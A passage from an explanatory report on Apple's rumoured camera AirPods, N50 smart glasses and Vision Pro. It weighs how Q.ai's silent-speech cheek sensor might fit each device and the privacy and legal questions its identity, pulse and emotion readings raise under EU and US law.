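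B798 has also been delayed. *Apple's AI hardware roadmap* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Apple first planned it for 2026. Inquisitr reported that Gurman still expected it in late 2027 when he wrote about Apple's glasses in November.

The name "AirPods Ultra" is much less certain than the product. *iOS 27 beta 2 hints at AirPods Pro with cameras* (Burkhardt, 2026) reported that the developer Sam Henri Gold had found references to an unreleased product under a code name. Two days later, *AirPods Ultra could beat Apple's smart glasses to market* (Chawake, 2026) connected the hidden code with the Ultra name. The Gadgeteer had already discussed "Ultra" as an alternative to "Pro 4", so the name probably didn't originate in the code. The name is plausible because Apple already sells an Apple Watch Ultra. However, the press also expected an "iPhone Ultra" that summer, but Apple called its folding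 phone the iPhone Duo.

### Low-resolution cameras for Siri

The cameras would let Siri see what is around the wearer. Someone could ask what to cook with the ingredients on the counter, get walking directions based on landmarks, or get a reminder when they pass the eggs in a supermarket. Bloomberg reported that each earbud would have a camera in a longer stem, but that users couldn't take photos or video with them.

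In August, MacRumors found a demonstration video in a test version of Apple's Mac software. Mendes's *AirPods with cameras get their clearest leak yet* describes a man holding up a book and asking Siri to remember it. The cameras aren't visible, and the earbuds look like the current AirPods Pro with somewhat thicker stems.

The same software contained code for controlling the cameras. MacRumors' *Camera AirPods Code Reveals Image Capture Resolution, Status Light, Person Detection* (2026) describes two modes:

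- In active mode, which a request to Siri probably triggers, each earbud captures 640 by 640 pixels. The software enlarges this to 1024 by 1024, about two and a half times as many pixels as the camera recorded.
- In passive mode, the earbuds capture 320 by 320 pixels. Possible triggers include nearby speech, a turn of the head and the wearer leaving a set area.

The software can discard a picture if the head moved too much or something blocked the view. The code probably belongs to the cancelled B790, so B798 could work differently.

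Accounts also differ on when the privacy light comes on. TechSpot and WIRED say it comes on when the earbuds send visual data away for processing, whereas 9to5Mac's *Here's everything we learned about AirPods with cameras this week* says it comes on during capture. If the light shows only transmission, the earbuds could photograph bystanders and analyse the picture without any visible sign, because they can do some processing themselves, such as checking whether a person is in view. Cult of Mac's *Leaked Apple code reveals how AirPods cameras will actually work* reports that the researcher who examined the code found nothing that would stop a capture because it included another person.

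### Why these cameras don't suit Q.ai's method

9to5Mac's *Apple's upcoming AirPods Pro 3 variant could debut a groundbreaking new feature* proposed the silent speech theory in April 2026. It argued that the ears are a poor place for cameras that look at the surroundings, so the cameras probably had another main purpose. It suggested that infrared cameras could work with the accelerometer, skin sensor and heart rate monitor to read silent speech, so Apple would only have to get the software right. The article presented this as personal opinion and cited no source. Wccftech's *A Neat Little Theory Links Apple's Acquisition Of Q.ai* repeated the idea as a theory.

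The video of the man with the book shows Apple using the cameras for the purpose that 9to5Mac doubted. 9to5Mac's guess was reasonable at the time, because hair and the wearer's cheek can block a camera beside the ear, and nobody had yet seen the video.

The leaked design also differs from Q.ai's sensor in ways that software can't fix:

| | Q.ai's sensor | Camera AirPods, according to the leaks |
|---|---|---|
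| Light | Laser | No laser mentioned |
| Target | The wearer's cheek | The surroundings |
| Pictures | 100 to 200 a second when active | Pairs of still images, on request or at a set rate |
| Detail | One brightness value per spot | 320 by 320 or 640 by 640 pixels |

The missing laser is the biggest problem. Q.ai's European patent, *EP 4381475 B1*, requires a source of coherent light aimed at the face, because ordinary light doesn't produce the speckle that reveals tiny movements. An infrared camera alone wouldn't be enough. Face ID has both a projector and a receiver, but Kuo compared the AirPods part only to the receiver. The leaked code mentions colour images but not infrared, although that doesn't rule out a separate infrared sensor.

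The camera's direction is nearly as serious a problem. A wide lens in the stem might see the edge of the wearer's cheek, but at a glancing angle. Without a laser, it could track only fairly large movements of the cheek's outline. These might be enough to distinguish a few exaggerated commands, but hardly enough to read sentences.

Low resolution doesn't count against the theory, though, because Q.ai's software reduces each laser spot to a single number. Speed might also be manageable if the earbud reduced the pictures to numbers itself instead of sending them over Bluetooth.

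### Putting a laser in the stem

Apple could instead add a separate laser sensor aimed at the face, as in the earbud that Wexler describes. But a sensor in the stem would sit farther from the skin and usually have a narrower view, according to Q.ai's own 2023 application.

If the sensor moved from 2 cm to 3 cm away from the skin and its field of view narrowed from 60° to 30°, the area it covers would fall from just over 4 cm² to about 2 cm². Most of that would be skin near the back of the cheek and the jaw, where movement reveals more about how far the mouth is open than about what the lips are doing. The sensor would probably be less accurate on words that differ mainly in lip shape.

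**Battery.** AirPods Pro 3 last up to eight hours with noise cancellation, or 6.5 hours with heart rate sensing during workouts. If nothing else differs between the two tests, heart rate sensing raises power use by about 23%. The effect of another sensor would depend on how often it runs:

battery life = 8 hours / (1 + k × s)

Here k is the sensor's power use as a share of the earbud's normal power use, and s is the share of the time the sensor is on. A sensor that used as much power as the rest of the earbud would cut battery life to four hours if it ran constantly, but only to 7.6 hours if it ran 5% of the time. If the wearer squeezed the stem to start it, the sensor wouldn't have to monitor for speech all day.

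**Heat.** An earbud has perhaps 15 cm² of outer surface, and still air removes roughly 0.015 watts from it for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. An extra 0.1 watts of continuous power would therefore warm it by six or seven degrees, which would be unpleasant in an ear. A command lasting a few seconds would cause little warming. Running the neural network in the charging case or on the phone would also reduce heat in the earbud.

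**Hair and beards.** Long hair or a headscarf can cover both the stem and the skin beside it. A beard may be worse, because sideburns grow on the part of the face closest to the stem, and the laser would light hairs that move differently from the skin underneath. A sensor on an arm could aim higher on the cheek and avoid most of this. Tacit's planned headphones use radio waves, which pass through hair more easily.

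**Fit.** *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) points out that earbuds sit close to the facial muscles and are less affected by body movement than wrist-worn devices. Earbuds can still rotate, and at 3 cm from the skin, a 5° turn would move the laser spots by about 2.6 mm, roughly a sixth of the width of the 2 cm² area. Apple would need to re-aim the beams each time the owner put the earbuds in, or train the software to handle the shift.

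None of these problems rules out recognizing a short list of silent commands. Recognizing open conversation from a smaller and less useful area of skin would be much harder.

### A simpler laser, and the missing link to Q.ai

Apple had its own idea for a laser that might fit an earbud better. Apple's *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor*, a patent application, proposes self-mixing interferometry, in which some of the reflected light re-enters the laser and changes its output. A simplified formula for the laser's power is:

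P = P₀ × [1 + m × cos(4πd/λ)]

P₀ is the normal power, m is the strength of the effect, d is the distance to the skin and λ is the wavelength. The power rises and falls once each time the skin moves by half a wavelength. At an infrared wavelength of 0.85 micrometres, a 10-micrometre movement produces about 24 cycles, which the sensor can count without a camera.

AppleInsider's *Future AirPods could get lasers to read the wearer's lips, process requests* explains that the beam could point at a spot inside the ear, where beards and long hair wouldn't block it. Apple received another patent on the technique in March 2026, according to Apple World Today's *Future Apple Watches and AirPods may respond to a user's head motion* (2026). But one beam measures only one spot, and the application describes identifying commands, which is much easier than transcribing sentences.

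AirPods might recognise a few silent commands without a laser. The EarCommand prototype used sonar in the ear canal to recognise commands from a list of 57. AirPods Pro already have the basic parts for sonar, a speaker and an inward-facing microphone, though Apple may not have designed them for the frequencies sonar needs.

No sourced report links Q.ai's technology to the camera AirPods. Nellis wrote that Apple did not say how it would use the technology, and Bloomberg suggested only that it could help "audio products" and Siri. The blog post *Apple Acquires Q.ai* quotes coverage that mentions future AirPods among several possible uses, but the coverage is also speculation.

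The timing makes a connection less likely. Kuo forecast the cameras 19 months before Apple announced the purchase, so Apple evidently had another use for them. TechSpot reported that B798 prototypes had nearly final hardware by June 2026, less than five months after the announcement. Apple would have had little time to add a laser, find room for it in the stem and test it on enough faces. Q.ai's sensor would more realistically go into a later generation of AirPods.

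## Apple's smart glasses and Vision Pro

Glasses frames extend across the front of the face, so they offer more places for a cheek sensor than earbuds do. Reporters expect Apple to release its first smart glasses, code-named N50, in late 2027. Apple already sells the Vision Pro headset, which has far more space and power, but its future is in doubt.

### The N50 prototypes

The most detailed description of N50 comes from a newsletter that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman published on 15 November 2026. According to Inquisitr, the glasses have no display, and Apple employees call them "AirPods for your face". The wearer needs a recent iPhone, which runs the apps and makes up for the glasses' limited processing power and memory. Some functions, such as listening to audio, could still work over Wi-Fi when the phone is out of reach.

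Apple has no plans for its smart glasses to support Android phones. In *Apple’s first smart glasses will reportedly put Siri and iPhone apps front*, Keverenge (2026) counts this as a disadvantage because Google's glasses work with iPhones.

Levytam (2026), in *Apple Smart Glasses Prototypes Reportedly Run visionOS 28*, reports that the processor comes from the Apple Watch line. A watch chip suits glasses because it can run on a very small battery. Apple had this approach in mind by May 2025, when Fortune carried a Bloomberg story about a specialised chip for glasses. That story gave the project's new code name as N401, but reporters still use N50.

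The software is a stripped-down version of visionOS 28, next year's operating system for the Vision Pro. In June, UploadVR's *No, Apple Didn't Cancel The Vision Headset Line Forever* had instead predicted that glasses would almost certainly get their own system, arguing that a headset's interface wouldn't suit them. But glasses without a display have hardly any interface to redesign.

The frames are a little slimmer than those of the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta. Some prototypes have oval camera openings that sit flush with the surface. A flat magnetic connector near the end of the left arm lets testers charge the glasses while wearing them, though Gurman doesn't know whether Apple will keep it. PhoneArena described four frame styles in acetate, a plastic common in higher-quality glasses, and reported that Apple was designing them itself. Meta and Google, by contrast, work with established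 eyewear companies.

Reports about the glasses' cameras have changed. UploadVR summarised earlier Gurman reports of two cameras, one for high-quality photos and video and one for computer vision. By November, the reported plan was for the cameras to serve as sensors for AI and accessibility features and not take photos. Siri could use them to identify a building, suggest a meal from what is in the fridge or translate a sign. If the later account is right, Apple has given up photography, one of the main uses of Meta's glasses.

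### Launch dates

Apple first intended to show the glasses at the end of 2026 and ship them by early 2027, according to Gurman, quoted in Tom's Guide. In February, AppleInsider still described a plan to start production in late 2026. On 31 May, Gurman reported that the launch had slipped to the end of 2027.

Explanations for the delay differ. Wareable attributes it to concerns about Apple's visual AI, the software that interprets what the cameras capture. TechSpot's *Apple's smart glasses may be delayed* (2026), from late July, connects a possible delay with privacy. Both may be true; WIRED's source gave the same two reasons for holding back the camera AirPods.

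iClarified's *Apple Smart Glasses Now Targeted for WWDC 2027 Reveal [Report]* (2026) reported that Apple was aiming to unveil the glasses at its developer conference in June 2027. In November, Gurman wrote that Apple still had that target and still planned to ship the glasses before the end of 2027. Much of the hardware was nearly final, but the software was late enough to put both dates at risk. No newer account had replaced his by early December.

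The plan leaves about six months between the unveiling and the first sales. Apple took eight months with the Vision Pro, which it showed in June 2023 and began selling in February 2024. The same gap would delay the first N50 sales until February 2028. Apple also depends on other companies to adapt their iPhone apps for Siri in time.

### Planned privacy measures

Apple reportedly plans to process AI requests on the device, leave out facial recognition and add new safeguards. The prototypes have a light on the front, and Apple is testing other, unspecified privacy features.

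Leaving out photography could help more than any of these. The two Harvard students who identified strangers through Meta's glasses couldn't do the same with N50 if Apple kept the camera images from both the wearer and other companies' apps. But bystanders would still see two lenses pointing at them and might not know that this model doesn't take pictures.

According to Inquisitr, the light indicates that the glasses are in use or charging, and testers can wear them while they charge. Unless Apple uses different colours or patterns, somebody facing the wearer couldn't tell whether the cameras were working or the glasses were charging.

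The meaning of "on-device" is also unclear. A watch chip can't run a large AI model, so the iPhone would do most of the work. Siri AI already sends some requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, and questions about pictures are among the more demanding requests. Apple could keep its promise of on-device processing for simple tasks, such as detecting a person, and still send harder ones to its servers.

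### Silent requests without a screen

AppleInsider expects the N50 glasses to rely heavily on voice and on what their cameras see. A phone user who doesn't want to speak can type instead, but the glasses have no keyboard, and nothing in the reports resembles Meta's wristband. A wearer who doesn't want to speak would have to take out the iPhone, which the glasses are supposed to make unnecessary.

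Silent speech would fill this gap for requests that a tap can't express, such as "reserve a table for two at eight". UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* argues that private text entry will be crucial if smart glasses are ever to replace the smartphone. That is reasonable for later glasses, but N50 needs a phone nearby, so silent speech would be a convenience for its owners.

Without a display, the wearer also has to check messages by ear, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Smart glasses usually play sound through small open speakers in the arms, and some of it leaks out. On a quiet train, the passenger in the next seat might not notice the wearer mouthing a private message but could hear Siri read it back. Playing the message through AirPods would solve this, but the wearer would need a second device.

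### Where a cheek sensor could go

Q.ai's European patent, *EP 4381475 B1*, allows for a glasses frame, which would have to carry the laser and the light sensors. Fashionable glasses would need them somewhere less conspicuous than on the short arm shown in the drawings.

| Position | Skin it could read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rim of the frame | The high cheek | Far from the mouth, and little room in thin frames |
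| Underside of the arm | The back of the cheek and the jaw | A glancing angle, and hair in the way |
| Short arm hanging from the frame | The cheek beside the mouth | Everybody can see it |

The glancing angle is a serious problem. If the arm of the glasses sits 1 cm out from the cheek and the laser aims at a point 5 cm further down, the beam meets the skin at about 11°, which stretches each round spot to about five times its width. On many faces, the cheekbone would also block part of the view.

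Distance makes it worse because a lens collects less of the reflected light from farther away. At 5 cm, the same lens catches about a sixth as much as at 2 cm. Apple could use a stronger laser, but that would take more power, and a laser so close to the eyes must stay within strict safety limits.

Another Q.ai patent application (Wexler, 2025) allows for a non-coherent light source. An ordinary infrared LED would be simpler to fit than a laser, but it wouldn't produce the speckle that reveals the smallest movements. A sensor on a spectacle frame would be awkwardly positioned, so it would need to be as sensitive as possible.

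A test of other glasses gives an idea of the power problem. The Cornell group behind EchoSpeech, the glasses that sense the face with ultrasound, compared their method with a camera. Innovation Toronto quotes the researcher Cheng Zhang as putting battery life at ten hours with sound and 30 minutes with a camera. If ten hours is taken as the life of the glasses with the camera off, then:

battery life = 10 hours / (1 + 19 × s)

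Here s is the share of time the camera runs. At 1%, the battery lasts 8.4 hours, long enough for about 60 silent requests of five seconds each. At 5%, it lasts 5.1 hours.

*Facial movements wake up wearable* describes an idle mode for Q.ai's sensor that takes 20 pictures a second all day, a tenth of the fastest active rate. On these figures, idling alone would cut battery life from ten hours to about 3.4 if power use falls in proportion to the picture rate. Q.ai's sensor probably needs much less power than Cornell's camera because it can immediately discard most of each picture. Even so, starting the sensor with a tap on the frame would be safer than watching the face all day.

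Processing is less of an obstacle. The glasses would only have to reduce the pictures to a few thousand numbers a second and send those numbers to the iPhone, which could run the neural network. A chip from the Apple Watch line might be able to handle the processing on the glasses.

No sourced report puts a cheek-facing sensor in N50. Gurman reported that the glasses should have space for more sensors than the camera AirPods, so one could fit in principle. UploadVR named smart glasses as a possible home for Q.ai's technology, along with AirPods stems and future Vision headsets, but it was speculating. The timing also makes such a sensor less likely, because Apple had nearly finished much of the hardware less than ten months after it announced the purchase.

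A nose-pad sensor for whispers, like Sony's NasoVoce prototype, would be much easier to add, and whispering is the use Apple mentioned. Mouthed requests are more likely in a later model. According to UploadVR, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Apple glasses with a display in both lenses in 2029, and those could show the wearer a mouthed message before sending it.

### Entering text on Vision Pro

The Vision Pro shows apps floating in the room or in a virtual landscape. To type, the wearer taps the keys of a floating keyboard, or looks at each key and pinches two fingers together. They can also dictate or connect a physical keyboard. Apple's *Create spatial photos from your 2D images* explains that since visionOS 2 the headset has recognised Apple's Magic Keyboard and kept it visible inside a virtual landscape.

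The Vision Pro's floating keyboard is slow for anything longer than a password. If looking and pinching takes a second for each key, a ten-word message of about 50 characters takes 50 seconds. Dictating it takes about four seconds, but everyone in the room can hear it. A physical keyboard is fast and private, but the wearer has to bring one and have somewhere to put it.

Silent dictation would help Vision Pro users most on a plane or in a shared office. They would need it in fewer situations than people who wear glasses in shops and on buses, because they are often at home alone and can speak aloud, or at a desk with a keyboard.

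### What the headset's cameras already see

Some of the Vision Pro's cameras point downwards to follow the wearer's hands, even when the hands rest in the lap. The headset covers only the upper face, so these cameras can also capture the lower part. In video calls, the headset uses this view to animate the lips and jaw of the wearer's Persona, the likeness that the other person sees.

Animating a mouth is much easier than reading words from it. A Persona can look convincing even if its lips are slightly wrong, but telling two words apart can depend on a small difference in lip shape. The cameras also look down past the nose and upper lip, so they see little of the tongue. Most lip-reading software was trained on videos of people facing the camera. To train its own, Apple would have to record many people from this angle.

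Still, Apple could try this on headsets that people already own, without a laser or any other new part. Only Apple can test whether the downward view is good enough for lip-reading, because it doesn't give ordinary apps access to these cameras.

### Why silent dictation might suit a headset

A future headset could also carry Q.ai's sensor. A headset's lower edge sits just above the cheeks, so a laser there would have a shorter, more direct path to the skin than one in the arm of a pair of glasses. However, the padding presses on the upper cheek and might restrict the skin movement that the sensor measures.

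A sensor that used half a watt would hardly affect the Vision Pro's battery life. The headset's external battery holds about 36 watt-hours and lasts roughly two and a half hours in general use, so the headset draws about 14 watts. Adding the sensor would shorten the battery life by about five minutes. In smart glasses with a one-watt-hour battery, the same sensor would drain the whole battery in two hours on its own.

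The display is an even bigger advantage. The wearer could see the words as they mouth them and notice if "can't" had become "can". The headset could also show other likely words under a doubtful one and, because it tracks the eyes, let the wearer pick one with a glance and a pinch. In Madishetty's experiment, a language model often missed the best of the recogniser's candidates. The wearer knows what they meant to say, so they should choose better, at least when the right words are on the list.

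All of this is inferred from the hardware. UploadVR and Ynetnews both suggested that Apple could use Q.ai's technology in the Vision Pro, but neither cited a source, and Apple has not commented.

### The Vision Pro today

Apple released the current Vision Pro in October 2025, adding its M5 chip, a softer headband and longer battery life (Apple, 2025). It costs $3,499. MacRumors' *Apple Releases visionOS 27 With Siri AI and New Spatial Experiences* (2026) reports that the September software update, which brought the new Siri, works on both versions of the headset.

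Reporters disagree about whether Apple will make another Vision Pro. In April 2026, MacRumors claimed that Apple had given up on the headset after poor sales of the M5 model and broken up the team. In June, Kuo wrote that John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in September, had removed headsets from the product plan. iClarified's *Apple Overhauls XR Roadmap, Focuses on Smart Glasses [Kuo]* (2026) describes only two projects left in Kuo's version of the plan, both glasses.

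Gurman disagreed. MacRumors' *Cheaper, Lighter Apple Vision Pro Successor Could Arrive in Late 2028* (2026) relays his view that the headset business is "on ice" until Apple can make a slimmer and cheaper model. Meanwhile, Apple has moved former members of the Vision team to the glasses project. UploadVR agreed with Gurman, citing its own source and an interview in which Ternus called this the "early innings" of spatial computing, Apple's term for blending apps with the user's surroundings.

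UploadVR also argued that Apple wouldn't put so much work into visionOS for a product it meant to abandon. This argument is weaker now that N50 prototypes run a version of visionOS, because Apple also needs the system for its glasses. UploadVR's point about Apple's immersive video is stronger, because those films fill the wearer's whole view, which no glasses of the next few years could do. Making more of them is sensible only if Apple expects to keep selling headsets.

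The two sides differ less about the near future. Neither expects a new headset before late 2028, and both put the glasses first. AppleInsider's *visionOS 27 adds Siri AI to your spatial computing environment* (2026) describes the cut to the headset's hardware team as temporary, which fits Gurman's account better than Kuo's.

### The successor, N224

In late September, Gurman described the next headset, code-named N224, in more detail. AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026) compares it to Meta's new VR Glasses. 男子ハック's *Apple、Vision Proの全面刷新を4つの方向で検討 発売は早くても2028年後半か* (2026), a Japanese summary of Gurman's newsletter, reports that Meta's glasses weigh about 100 grams and have their processor and battery in a separate pack. Meta plans to sell them in the United States in spring 2027 for $1,299.99, a little over a third of the Vision Pro's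 price.

Apple is considering about four designs. One would move the processor and other parts into an external unit, as Meta has done. The Vision Pro already has an external battery, but some executives dislike moving more out of the headset and want something closer to the current design. For that option, Apple is testing lighter materials such as plastic and titanium.

Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple working on new Vision Pro, with different form factors*, expects N224 to be a full successor to the M5 model, possibly at a lower price. Apple had earlier planned a cheaper headset, which the press called Vision Air, but shelved it in 2025. It also considered a model that relied on a Mac for computing, but never released it.

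The 2028 date is less certain than AppleInsider's title suggests. MacRumors' *New Vision Pro Headset* (2026) gives late 2028 or early 2029 as the earliest likely release date, and Apple hasn't decided whether to sell N224. Chawake (2026) is more pessimistic in *Apple’s next Vision Pro reportedly on ‘life support’ amid design debate*.

Q.ai's engineers joined Apple too late to have much influence on N50, but N224's design is undecided, so they could still ask for space on its lower edge and have two years to test a sensor there. An external unit could also run the neural network without adding weight or heat to the face.

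## Identity, emotion and heart rate: what else the sensor could read

A sensor that reads words from the cheek also collects information about the wearer. Nellis reported that a patent application Q.ai filed in 2025 covers identifying people and assessing their emotions, heart rate and breathing rate. Apple did not mention these uses when it announced the purchase and has not publicly said whether it plans any of them.

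Q.ai has published no test results for these abilities either. The claims about pulse and breathing are still believable because other researchers measure both in much the same way, but the claims about emotion are much weaker.

### Recognising the wearer

Q.ai's software identifies a person by comparing their skin movements, for instance as they silently say a password, with stored samples from the owner. The inventors suggest storing at least 10, 50 or 100 samples per person. If the movements match, the device could unlock a phone, approve a payment or open a calendar. The owner could silently ask for their mother's birthday, while a stranger wearing the same earbuds would get only public information.

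The sensor could plausibly identify users because people articulate differently. AESSI, the system with electrodes around the ears, recognised far fewer sentences from new users than from people in its training data, and the differences that caused those errors could help tell people apart. *Jawthenticate* describes an ear-worn research system that identifies users from jaw motion and facial vibrations, even when their speech is inaudible. However, the software would have to avoid mistaking a shifted earbud for a new person.

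Q.ai's inventors put the chance of a wrong identification below one in 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000, depending on the design. Apple gives the last figure for the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID. The range is so wide that the inventors' figures are targets rather than measurements. They also suggest accepting a match at 90%, 95% or 99% certainty. If those percentages are accurate, a match at exactly 99% would be wrong one time in 100, which is too often for a payment.

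*Using Pattern Analysis to Provide Continuous Authentication* (2024) covers a way to keep checking, throughout a transaction, that the same person is wearing the device, whereas Face ID normally checks only at the start. A bank could stop a transfer if someone else took over the call, and a university could check who is sitting an online exam.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the software checks twice a second and wrongly rejects the owner once in 10,000 checks. A ten-minute call involves 1,200 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11% if the errors are independent. The inventors allow for several attempts before the system acts, which would prevent most of these interruptions but give an impostor a little more time.

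### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat pushes blood through the small vessels in the skin. The vessels swell and lift the surface slightly, and the blood cells speed up. Some of the laser light enters the skin and scatters off those cells, so the speckle changes faster just after a beat. Breathing adds a slower rhythm because it moves the head a little and affects blood flow.

*Speckle Sensing*, from the Dutch research centre Holst Centre, describes measuring heart rate and breathing from laser light on the skin, without contact. The centre says the method works more reliably across skin tones and is less affected by poor circulation, presumably compared with sensors that measure how much light the blood absorbs. The AirPods Pro 3 already measure heart rate with an absorption sensor, so Apple doesn't need Q.ai for that, though speckle sensing might do it better.

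Q.ai's sensor wouldn't need its fast mode to track heart rate and breathing. At its idle rate of 20 pictures a second, it would take about 17 pictures per heartbeat at 72 beats a minute and 80 per breath at 15 breaths a minute. It could therefore record both all day without decoding speech. Exercise would make this harder, because a runner's steps and heartbeats might both come at about 170 a minute. The software would need a motion sensor to tell them apart.

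In the filings, heart rate mainly supports speech recognition. If a fast pulse suggests that the wearer is running, the software can ignore the extra facial movement. Another patent application, which covers changes in neuromuscular activity over time, is closer to a medical use. The device would learn how the wearer's face normally moves and report departures from that pattern. This might reveal the facial weakness that often accompanies a stroke, but a dentist's injection would also change how the cheek moves. Apple would need clinical trials before it could sell this as a warning system.

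### Emotion and attention

The proposed method identifies emotion by matching small facial movements to a stored table of expressions and their supposed meanings. TREA's *Yonatan Wexler*, a list of the inventor's patents, includes two related applications from January 2025. The first would infer what somebody thinks of a film or an advert while they watch it. The second would change how the device presents something, such as a message, according to how engaged the wearer seems. The inventors also suggest projecting a smiley face onto the cheek of a happy wearer.

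Researchers can check a pulse reading against electrodes on the chest, but no instrument can confirm which emotion a person feels. They usually rely on what people say they feel, or on the emotion a situation was meant to produce.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, is the main review of the evidence. It examined whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise reliably produce the expressions people associate with them, and whether each expression is specific to one emotion. It found the links too weak and variable to infer a person's emotion from facial movement alone. Angry adults scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they concentrate.

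Even a perfect scowl detector would therefore be a poor anger detector. Suppose somebody is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 30% of that time, and scowls during 5% of the rest:

chance of anger given a scowl = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 24%

About three in four reports of anger would be wrong, and a more sensitive laser wouldn't help.

Later work supports parts of both sides. *Do emotions result in their predicted facial expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined earlier studies and found that people usually felt these emotions without showing the full predicted expression. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across the world. Faces clearly carry some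 information, but a link between an expression and a situation, such as smiling at weddings, doesn't establish what a particular person feels.

Q.ai's sensor is further limited because it reads the cheek. It might detect the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth, but not the brow muscles used in scowling. Speech moves the same part of the cheek, so the software would have to distinguish smiling from speaking.

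Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* called the emotion claims concerning, but noted that ordinary cameras can already try to read emotions. Apple has had access to such technology since January 2016, when it bought Emotient, which analysed facial expressions. Fortune (2016) reported at the time that companies in the field were helping retailers prevent shoplifting and judge what shoppers thought of displays. Apple has not announced a product that infers its users' emotions from their faces.

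### Words the wearer did not mean to send

Unlike a microphone, a silent speech sensor could pick up a remark that somebody half-forms and then decides not to say aloud. IBTimes UK's *Apple's Israel Startup Q.ai Buy Sparks Boycott Calls* reported unease among iPhone users and raised the prospect of devices picking up "what you never say out loud".

Q.ai's documents partly support this worry. According to *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements*, facial muscles can articulate words when a person thinks of them with the mouth closed. Patent Leaderboard's *Aviad Maizels* lists a June 2025 patent on starting an action when the device detects an "intention to speak". But in the experiment by Nalborczyk and colleagues, electrodes could not identify imagined words better than chance. The sensor probably can't read passing thoughts, but it is more likely to pick up words when someone moves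 their lips while reading or rehearses an argument before a meeting.

The inventors recognise the problem and give the example of a swear word that the wearer never meant to say. Their main safeguard is an intensity threshold. The software measures how much the skin moves, interprets strong movements and ignores weak ones, even when it could read them.

The weakness is that discreet speech also involves small movements. Imagine that deliberate words average 10 units of movement and stray ones 6, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2:

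| Threshold | Deliberate words missed | Stray words read |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 16% | 16% |
| 10 units | 50% | 2% |

A threshold strict enough to protect the wearer would make the product almost useless. The threshold is also only a software setting, which the inventors would let the wearer, a professional fitter or the system itself adjust. They suggest lowering it in rain because water droplets scatter the light, but this could let more stray words through.

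A button protects the wearer much better than a threshold alone. If somebody forms 1,000 stray words a day, a threshold of 8 units would let about 160 through. If a button also limited the sensor to ten minutes of a 16-hour day, and the stray words were evenly spread, fewer than two would get through. Automatic triggers, such as a slightly open mouth, protect less because the wearer may not realise that the device has started reading.

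Playing the words back in the wearer's ear would prevent an unwanted message only if the device waited for approval before sending it. Q.ai's synthetic voice for phone calls is meant to keep up with the conversation, which leaves the wearer little time to reject the words.

### What processing on the device protects

Privacy Guides noted that nobody outside Apple knows whether the processing would happen on the device or in the cloud. Face ID works entirely on the device, and Privacy Guides thought it would make sense for this technology to do the same.

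*Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* describes a server that collects training data from users' devices, including silent and spoken words, to improve the system for each person. Apple would have to change this design or ask users for permission.

Keeping everything on the device would prevent Apple's staff from reading the raw signal and a data-centre break-in from exposing it. But a misread message could still reach the wrong person, an app could still store the text it receives, and somebody who could unlock the phone might read a record of what its owner had silently said.

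Discarding the pictures would help less than it might seem, because the remaining brightness values are enough to recognise words and would probably reveal the pulse too.

To protect identity data, the inventors propose encryption and a secure area of the processor, which are sensible precautions. They also suggest storing a hash, a short code calculated from the data. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because two recordings of the same face are never identical and even a tiny difference produces a completely different code. The system would need a method that tolerates small differences. Strong protection is especially important because people can replace a stolen password but can't easily change how their face moves.

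### European law

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. This would cover pulse measurements used to assess health and sensor data used to recognise the wearer. Even without those uses, the words the sensor decodes are personal data.

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers physical and behavioural characteristics whether or not they identify anyone, so movements of facial skin would very likely count. Detecting that someone is about to speak arguably means inferring an intention. But the Act's introductory text excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions and movements, and regulators would probably exclude a wake-up trigger too.

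Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. UC Today's *Apple Taps Q.ai Tech* imagined "emotion-aware systems" changing how workers take part in meetings. An employer in the EU generally couldn't use earbuds to monitor staff moods.

Outside those settings, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes emotion recognition. Apple could sell a mood feature to consumers before then without meeting the high-risk duties, though the GDPR would still apply. A feature that only confirms the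 wearer is the owner isn't on the high-risk list.

### Illinois and the neural data laws

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting certain identifiers, including voiceprints and scans of "face geometry", but not pulse or emotion. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

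Speckle may or may not count as a scan of face geometry. Q.ai's sensor records how spots on the cheek move, not the shape of the face. A court might accept that distinction, or it might decide that the law was meant to cover any use of a laser to identify people by their faces. Storing the data only on the device would help Apple in either case. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over Touch ID and Face ID because users controlled the data on their own devices.

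Several states have also passed laws on neural data, meaning information from the nervous system. A plaintiff would surely quote Q.ai's application, which describes "a system for sensing neural activity". But the sensor measures only light reflected from the skin, which moves when the facial nerve activates a muscle. Connecticut's law is also limited to data from the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord, and the facial nerve is part of the peripheral nervous system.

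| State | What counts as neural data | Would Q.ai's laser sensor qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of central or peripheral nerve activity, protected when used for identification | Arguable, but only if it identifies the wearer |
| California | Measurements of either system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Probably not |
| Montana | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects such as movement | Almost certainly not |
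| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | No |

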